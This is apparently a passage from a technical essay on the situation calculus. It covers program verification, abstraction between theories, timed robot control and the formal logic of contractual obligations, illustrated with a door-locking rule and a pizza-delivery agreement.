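To prove it, let the function return the plan's four actions and then alternate Goto(A) and Goto(C). AC stays open throughout, so every step is possible. The stronger claim that the robot gets to C on *every* path is false, because the robot could go back and forth between A and B forever.

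A claim about every path can also be true merely because there are no paths. If a robot is shut in A and has no possible action, no path starts from its situation, so "On every path from here, the robot reaches C" is true. Khan and Lespérance regard situations without possible actions as artificial and suggest adding a do-nothing action that is always possible. The claim is then false, as it should be, because the robot can stay in A forever.

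Khan and Lespérance's own example is a game like Minesweeper. The agent can visit cells or flag them, but it can't visit a flagged cell, and it dies if it visits a mine. They prove that on some path it eventually solves the puzzle, with every mine flagged and every other cell visited. They also prove that if there is at least one mine, the agent dies on some path, and if there are none, it survives on every path. The first result shows only that a successful sequence of moves exists, and an agent that doesn't know where the mines are can't pick it out.

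### What a program can decide

No algorithm can check all such claims for every theory, but checking them for the robot is easy. The robot is in one of three rooms, and each of the two doors is open or shut, so there are at most twelve states. Without Close, the robot can reach only five of them from S0, because AB never shuts and the robot can't enter C until AC is open. With Close, it can reach all twelve. A program can examine every state and every move between them, even though there are infinitely many situations. This method is called *model checking*, and Lespérance notes that it works for any theory with finitely many objects.

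Engineers often want to check a program and not just a list of actions. Golog is a programming language built on the situation calculus, and ConGolog adds concurrent execution. A program can test a condition (φ?), do one thing after another (δ₁; δ₂), choose between two (δ₁ | δ₂), pick an object (πx) or repeat something any number of times (δ*). For the robot, one could write

(OpenAll | πx Goto(x))*; In(C)?

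In this program, the robot presses the button or goes to some room, any number of times, and must finish in C. Do(δ, s, s′) means that program δ, started in s, can finish in s′. Finding an s′ that this program can reach from S0 is the same problem as finding a plan.

Zarrieß and Claßen, in *Decidable Verification of Golog Programs over Non-Local Effect Actions*, explain that checking whether a Golog program has a desired temporal property is undecidable in general because of the quantifiers, the range of effects actions can have, and the programming language's constructs. Researchers have therefore looked for restrictions that make the problem decidable without requiring finitely many objects.

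*Bounded Situation Calculus Action Theories* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and Patrizi, 2015) studies theories in which the number of objects or tuples of objects for which the fluents hold never exceeds a fixed constant. Such theories are called *bounded*. If our robot carried parcels and could hold at most ten at once, a theory that recorded only the parcels on board would be bounded, even if the robot handled infinitely many over time. Adding a fluent that held for every parcel ever delivered would break the bound. For bounded theories, a program can decide temporal properties expressed in a powerful first-order logic, and it can also check whether a theory stays within its bound.

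Another restriction limits the language to *C2*, which is first-order logic with only two variables but with counting quantifiers, such as "there is exactly one". C2 can express that the robot is in exactly one room, but not that "above" is transitive, because that takes three variables. *LTLf Synthesis on First-Order Agent Programs in Nondeterministic Environments* (2024) uses a theory of this kind to deal with opponents like the caretaker. The environment controls part of the program, and the method looks for a policy that meets a temporal specification whatever the environment does. The method allows unboundedly many objects, and actions that affect objects other than their arguments.

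A robot that runs for a long time also has to keep its facts up to date. *Progression* replaces the initial facts with facts about the situation after an action. The robot can then answer new questions from those, without regressing each question through its whole history. In general, the updated facts can't be written in first-order logic. *On the Size Complexity and Decidability of First-Order Progression* gives conditions under which they can, and bounds their size:

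- An action has *local effects* if it affects only objects named in its arguments. The updated theory then grows at most in proportion to the old one, if the vocabulary is fixed.
- A *normal* action may affect other objects too. The effects on such a fluent must not depend on any fluent that the action changes in this wider way. The initial facts may say about such a fluent only that some condition is necessary or sufficient for it. The size of the updated theory is then at most proportional to the square of the old size.

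Our robot's Goto(B) doesn't have local effects, because it also changes whether the robot is in A, which the action doesn't name. Goto(A, B) would have local effects, because it names both places. OpenAll names no doors, so its effects aren't local either, but it is normal. It opens every door unconditionally, and "d is open if and only if d = AB" gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a door to be open.

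The 2026 paper also proves that if the facts begin in one of two decidable fragments of first-order logic, they stay in that fragment after each update. One fragment allows only two variables, and the other consists of universal statements with constants. Otherwise, an update could turn an answerable question into an undecidable one. However, the size bounds apply to one action at a time, so they don't rule out rapid growth over many actions.

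### From an abstract plan to a detailed one

Another way to make proofs manageable is to do them in a simpler, abstract theory and carry the results over to a detailed one. *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* connects the two with a *refinement mapping*, which maps each abstract action to a ConGolog program that carries it out and each abstract fluent to a formula in the detailed theory.

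In the paper's example, an agent has to take shipment 123 from a warehouse to a café. The abstract theory has major routes and an action of delivering. The detailed theory has individual roads, some of which may be closed. Part of the mapping is:

| Abstract theory | Detailed theory |
|---|---|
| take route A | take a road to L1, then a road from L1 to the destination |
| deliver the shipment | unload it, then get a signature |
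| the shipment is delivered | it is unloaded and signed for |
| the shipment has priority | the weather is bad, or the shipment is express |

The abstract theory is a *sound abstraction* if every model of the detailed theory has a matching model of the abstract one. In matching models, corresponding situations agree on the abstract fluents, and an abstract action is possible exactly when the program for it can run. To show soundness, one proves three things in the detailed theory:

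1. The translations of the abstract initial facts are true.
2. After any sequence of translated actions, the translated precondition of each abstract action is true exactly when its program can run.
3. The programs change the translated fluents as the abstract successor state axioms require.

If the abstract theory then proves that a plan works, the detailed theory proves that some way of carrying it out works too. The abstract plan here is to take route A, take route C and deliver the shipment. Its detailed version has six actions: taking four roads, unloading and getting a signature. A planner can work out each abstract action in turn without revising earlier choices, because every way of carrying out an abstract action has the same effect on the abstract fluents. This can shrink the search exponentially.

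A sound abstract theory can still omit relevant facts. This one leaves open whether shipment 123 has priority, so it doesn't rule out the agent taking route B, which is closed to priority shipments. In the detailed theory, the shipment is express, and no version of that plan can be carried out. An abstraction is *complete* if it also settles every such question that the detailed theory settles. Adding that the shipment has priority and listing all the routes would make this one complete.

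A result proved in the abstract theory carries over to the detailed one only as a claim about the situations at the end of each abstract action. In the abstract theory, the robot among doors is always in some room, but in a detailed theory where crossing a threshold takes time, it is in neither room halfway through. Soundness also depends on which events the detailed theory lists. If it gains an event that can close every road into the café, route C may be impossible even though its abstract precondition is true, and the second condition fails.

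Engineers usually have to write the abstract theory themselves. *An Automatic Sound and Complete Abstraction Method for Generalized Planning* (2025) automates this for certain families of planning problems, and *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025) uses language models to write the theory.

A theory of a physical robot can leave out the details that a guarantee is about. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (Hofmann, 2023) describes a logistics robot whose depth camera can interfere with a machine's light barrier. The camera should be off when the robot doesn't need it, but it takes time to start, so the robot has to turn it on well before it grasps anything. An engineer can't prove that the camera is off at the right times from a theory that mentions only moving and grasping.

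Hofmann models the camera and similar parts as automata with clocks and adds timing rules that link them to the abstract actions. He proves that it is decidable whether a controller can carry out a given Golog program and obey these rules whatever the environment does. His algorithm builds such a controller if one exists, but it scales poorly. Under simplifying assumptions, he reduces the problem to finding a reachable state in the automata, which existing tools do much faster.

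## Duties that begin and end under a contract

The robot can't be in two rooms at once, because no situation in its theory allows it. People, however, can break the rules that apply to them. Demolombe and Pozos Parra (2009), in *Integrating State Constraints and Obligations in Situation Calculus*, illustrate the difference with a bus driver. In a traffic jam he has to stop, since two vehicles can't be in the same place. At a red light he ought to stop, but he can still drive on. If we wrote the red-light rule as a state constraint, the theory would have no situation in which he breaks it, so we couldn't work out what should happen to him if he did.

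Contracts consist largely of rules about when duties begin and end. *Logical Foundations of Smart Contracts* (Kalala, 2025) outlines a doctoral project to state such rules in the situation calculus for *smart contracts*, which are programs that monitor or carry out a legal agreement. The project needs a logic of obligation, and *Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus* (Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap, 2026) supplies one. Neither paper contains a contract, and the example in the 2026 paper is a workplace rule that an employee who unlocks a door has to lock it again and, after locking it, has to notify the manager.

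### Actions with times

Deadlines require clock times, so both papers add a sort for time points, which are real numbers. Every action has its time as an argument. For example, Unlock(D, 10) is the action of unlocking door D at time 10. Two functions give the times of actions and situations:

Time(Unlock(d, t)) = t

StartTime(Result(a, s)) = Time(a)

Each type of action has its own version of the first axiom. By the second, a situation starts when the action that leads to it happens, and it lasts until the next action. For a history to be executable, there is now the further condition that no action a comes before the start of the situation s in which it happens:

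StartTime(s) ≤ Time(a)

Because an action includes its time, unlocking D at 10 and unlocking it at 11 are different actions. They lead to different situations if a situation is read as a history of actions.

### A door that ought to be locked

Kalala and colleagues treat obligation much as Moore treated knowledge. O(s, s′) means that s′ is an acceptable alternative to s, in which everything that is obligatory in s is true. A condition f is obligatory in s if it holds in every such alternative:

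Holds(Duty(f), s) ↔ ∀s′ [O(s, s′) → Holds(f, s′)]

In Moore's account, the actual situation is always among those a person considers possible. For duties, a situation s doesn't have to be an alternative to itself. The door can therefore be unlocked in s but locked in every alternative to s, which means it ought to be locked in s but isn't.

Unlocking the door changes the alternatives:

O(Result(Unlock(D, t), s), s′) ↔ ∃s₁ ∃a [O(s, s₁) ∧ s′ = Result(a, s₁) ∧ Holds(Locked(D), s′)]

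The new alternatives are the situations that some action could produce from the old ones and in which D is locked. An action that has nothing to do with any duty, such as walking to the door, just carries each alternative forward. Kalala and colleagues combine these cases into one long successor state axiom for O, and state a theorem about it with three parts:

- An action that creates a duty to bring about f makes f obligatory.
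- If f is obligatory and the next action leaves f true, f stops being obligatory.
- If f is obligatory and the next action leaves f false, f is still obligatory.

If we add that no other action creates the duty, we get a successor state axiom for the duty itself:

Holds(Duty(Locked(D)), Result(a, s)) ↔ ∃t a = Unlock(D, t) ∨ [Holds(Duty(Locked(D)), s) ∧ ¬Holds(Locked(D), Result(a, s))]

In the paper's example, Unlock(D, 30) creates the duty to have the door locked. Lock(D, 40) ends that duty and creates the duty to notify the manager, which Notify(M, 50) ends.

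The paper proves only the part about ending duties, and the proof has a gap. As the text describes the rule, when the employee notifies the manager, we carry each alternative forward through the same action and keep only the results in which the manager hasn't been notified. No such results exist, because after this action the manager has always been notified. With no alternatives left, the definition makes everything obligatory, including what the employee has just done. The full axiom, read literally, does leave some alternatives, through a clause intended for actions that create duties, but that clause also lets a duty lapse after an unrelated action, such as walking to another door.

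One can avoid the problem by making each duty a separate fluent and taking an axiom like the one above as basic. Pozos-Parra and Demolombe, in *The Chisholm paradox and the situation calculus*, use obligation fluents with their own successor state axioms. But duties then no longer have logical consequences automatically. If an employee ought to have the door locked and the alarm on, one needs a further axiom to conclude that the door ought to be locked.

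### A pizza within half an hour

The 2026 paper cites an agreement that suits this simpler treatment. Daskalopulu's *Modelling Legal Contracts as Processes* studies long engineering contracts, such as those for buying natural gas, and uses a telephone order as a small example with similar features. At 7 pm Peter orders a pizza from Susan for £13.95. She promises to deliver it within half an hour and to take £1 off the bill if the driver is late. Daskalopulu drew the agreement as a diagram of states, without a formal semantics, but thought it could feasibly be implemented using something like the situation calculus.

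The following axioms adapt the agreement to timed actions. Duty(x, f) now names the party x who has the duty. Ordering creates Susan's duty and delivering ends it:

Holds(Duty(Susan, Delivered), Result(a, s)) ↔ ∃t a = Order(t) ∨ [Holds(Duty(Susan, Delivered), s) ∧ ¬∃t a = Deliver(t)]

The deadline has to be an event too, since a new situation starts only when something happens. Let Deadline be an internal event with Time(Deadline) = 7:30, and let no executable history contain a later action unless Deadline comes first. If Susan still has her duty at that point, she is in breach:

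Holds(Breach, Result(a, s)) ↔ [a = Deadline ∧ Holds(Duty(Susan, Delivered), s)] ∨ Holds(Breach, s)

The duty axiom has no clause for Deadline, so Susan still has to deliver after missing it. Lawyers and computer scientists who study compliance call this a *perdurant* obligation. As *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* (2014) explains, missing the deadline violates such an obligation but leaves it in force, typically with a penalty added. Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap (2025), in *Specifying an Obligation Taxonomy in the Non-Markovian Situation Calculus*, give a general test for the violation. With s₁ for the situation where the duty begins and d for the one at the deadline, it amounts to

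∀s [s₁ ≤ s ∧ s ≤ d → ¬Holds(f, s)]

so the duty to bring about f is violated if f is false all the way from s₁ to d. The test looks back over past situations, which is why the title includes "non-Markovian". The pizza axioms don't need to look back, because the duty fluent already records whether Susan has delivered.

A delivery at exactly 7:30 could come before or after Deadline in the history. *Proving Regulatory Compliance* (2021) treats a requirement as met in time unless the deadline comes strictly before the act that meets it. By that rule, the delivery should come first.

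Peter's duty begins when the pizza arrives, and the price depends on whether Susan is in breach:

Holds(Duty(Susan, Delivered), s) ∧ ¬Holds(Breach, s) → Holds(Duty(Peter, Paid(£13.95)), Result(Deliver(t), s))

Holds(Duty(Susan, Delivered), s) ∧ Holds(Breach, s) → Holds(Duty(Peter, Paid(£12.95)), Result(Deliver(t), s))

Paying the amount due ends his duty. Now compare two histories in which the only different action is the delivery, at 7:20 in one and 7:40 in the other. In both, Peter hands over £12.95 at 7:45:

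| Time | Event, if Susan is on time | Duties afterwards | Event, if Susan is late | Duties afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7:00 | Order | Susan must deliver | Order | Susan must deliver |
| 7:20 | Deliver | Peter must pay £13.95 | none | Susan must deliver |
| 7:30 | Deadline | Peter must pay £13.95 | Deadline | Susan must deliver, and is in breach |
| 7:40 | none | Peter must pay £13.95 | Deliver | Peter must pay £12.95 |
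| 7:45 | Pay £12.95 | Peter must pay £13.95 | Pay £12.95 | none |

The same payment settles the bill in the late history but not in the punctual one. These axioms don't represent partial payments, so we would need a fluent for the balance to conclude that Peter owes only another £1.

Susan's discount is automatic, but other consequences of a breach often aren't. Daskalopulu points out that a breach more commonly gives the other party a legal *power*, which they can choose whether to use. If Peter could claim damages, for example, the axiom would be

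Holds(Breach, s) → Holds(Duty(Susan, DamagesPaid), Result(Claim(Peter, t), s))

The breach alone then creates no duty to pay damages. Peter has to claim them.

### When a road closes

In Kalala and colleagues' theorem, a duty ends only when an action leaves the required condition true. The paper says the agent must fulfil the duty by their own action, but its representation of actions doesn't include who performs them. So if a colleague locks the door, the employee's duty to have it locked also ends, and the duty to notify the manager begins. A contract may be stricter about who acts. For example, Daskalopulu lists delivery of the right pizza on time by somebody other than Susan as a possible breach.

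Kalala notes that legal contracts often have many exceptions, but gives no axiom for these exceptions. Kalala plans to write contracts in an existing specification language, Symboleo, and translate them into the situation calculus. *Towards the LLM-Based Generation of Formal Specifications from Natural-Language Contracts* (2024) explains that in Symboleo, specific conditions trigger an obligation, and a party with the right power can suspend or terminate it when other conditions are met. The thesis *Symboleo* uses state machines to describe the lifetimes of obligations and powers.

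A change of circumstances can also end a duty without anybody using a power. Under a rule from Demolombe and Pozos Parra, an agent ought not to be at the crossing if the traffic light is red. Once the light turns green, the agent no longer has that duty under the rule, despite having done nothing. This duty depends only on the present colour of the light, but Susan's duty comes from a past order, so an exception has to specify what cancels the order's effect.

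Neither of Kalala's papers has such an exception. As an illustration that comes from none of these sources, suppose that Susan is released if the police close Peter's road, Hunger Lane. We replace the axiom for her duty with

Holds(Duty(Susan, Delivered), Result(a, s)) ↔ ∃t a = Order(t) ∨ [Holds(Duty(Susan, Delivered), s) ∧ ¬∃t (a = Deliver(t) ∨ a = CloseRoad(t))]

Let the police close the road at 7:10 and reopen it at 7:35, and let everything else happen as in the late history:

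| Conclusion | Original axiom | Axiom with the release |
|---|---|---|
| After the road closes, Susan must deliver | true | false |
| After the deadline, Susan is in breach | true | false |
| After the delivery at 7:40, Peter must pay £12.95 | true | false |
| After the delivery at 7:40, Peter must pay something | true | false |

Under the original axiom, Susan still has her duty even if closing the road makes delivery impossible, because Poss and Duty are separate. Under the new axiom, she is released from it at 7:10. Peter then doesn't have to pay for the pizza, because his duty to pay begins only if Susan has a duty when she delivers.

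Someone drafting the agreement probably wouldn't want that. If the closure should excuse only lateness, we can keep the original duty axiom and add ¬Holds(Closed, s) to the condition for a breach. Susan then isn't in breach at 7:30, and Peter must pay the full £13.95 when the pizza arrives.

Under the release axiom, a closure at 7:35 ends Susan's duty but not her breach, because Breach stays true once it becomes true. A closure before 7:00 has no effect, because the order creates the duty even if the road is already closed.

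### What the authors proved and what they planned

Kalala and colleagues also extend regression to obligations and outline a proof that it gives correct answers. In their example, the employee unlocks the door at 10 and presses a button to open it at 20. Regression reduces the question of whether the door ought to be locked to whether some action would, in every alternative to S0 where the door is locked, leave it locked. Locking the door is such an action, so the answer is yes. They don't report a program, and they leave breaches, the duties that follow from them, and the specification of contracts to future work.

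The 2025 taxonomy covers breaches and includes four lemmas meant to show that its formulas match the informal definitions. One lemma is about *punctual* duties, which are in force at time t but not at t − 1 or t + 1. Its proof shows only that the duty is absent in the previous and next situations, which can start hours away from t.

Kalala and colleagues also add an action that compensates for a violation and must happen as soon as it is possible. Their condition blocks every action at or after the time when compensation is due, including the compensation itself, so the compensation can never take place. Adding an exception for it would fix this.

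Kalala reports having formalized obligations and smart contracts and completed part of a programming framework based on Golog and Prolog. The paper describes these steps but includes no obligation axioms, worked contract or program.

### "Within a reasonable time"

If Susan had promised to deliver within a reasonable time, the axioms would have no fixed deadline like 7:30. Adding a fluent for "a reasonable time has passed" is easy, but stating exactly when it becomes true is hard. A court might consider the weather, how busy the kitchen was, or what Susan said on the telephone, and nobody can list in advance everything it might consider, which is the qualification problem again. The meaning of "reasonable" also depends on context, as the meaning of "at Stanford" does, since a reasonable delay for a pizza is different from a reasonable delay for a gas field.

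The closest reply in this literature is about words for the manner of an action. Claßen and Delgrande, in *Dyadic Obligations over Complex Actions as Deontic Constraints in the Situation Calculus*, imagine a household robot that ought not to touch an antique vase, but ought to be gentle if it does have to move it. They give each action an extra argument for a set of *aspects*, so that closing a door gently is

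Close(Door; {gently})

Closing the door gently is a special case of closing the door, and it normally has the same effects. A duty can therefore require gentleness without a fluent for it, and one can add another aspect later without adding an argument to the action.

In the same way, "reasonably" could be an aspect of delivering. The theory could then express Susan's duty, but somebody would still have to decide whether a particular delivery had that aspect. Claßen and Delgrande's method answers the objection that such words can't appear in the axioms, but not the objection that the axioms can't determine how those words apply.

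We can instead leave the decision to a court and treat its ruling as an external event. If the court rules that 40 minutes was reasonable, Peter owes £13.95. If it rules otherwise, he owes £12.95. We can derive both results from the theory without predicting the ruling.

Even a clear breach may need a ruling of this kind. As Daskalopulu explains, if the promise Susan broke was a *condition* of the contract, Peter may declare the contract void and owe nothing. If it was a *warranty*, he may claim damages but still has to pay. Contracts don't usually label their promises this way, and the parties may have to go to court to find out which kind they agreed to.
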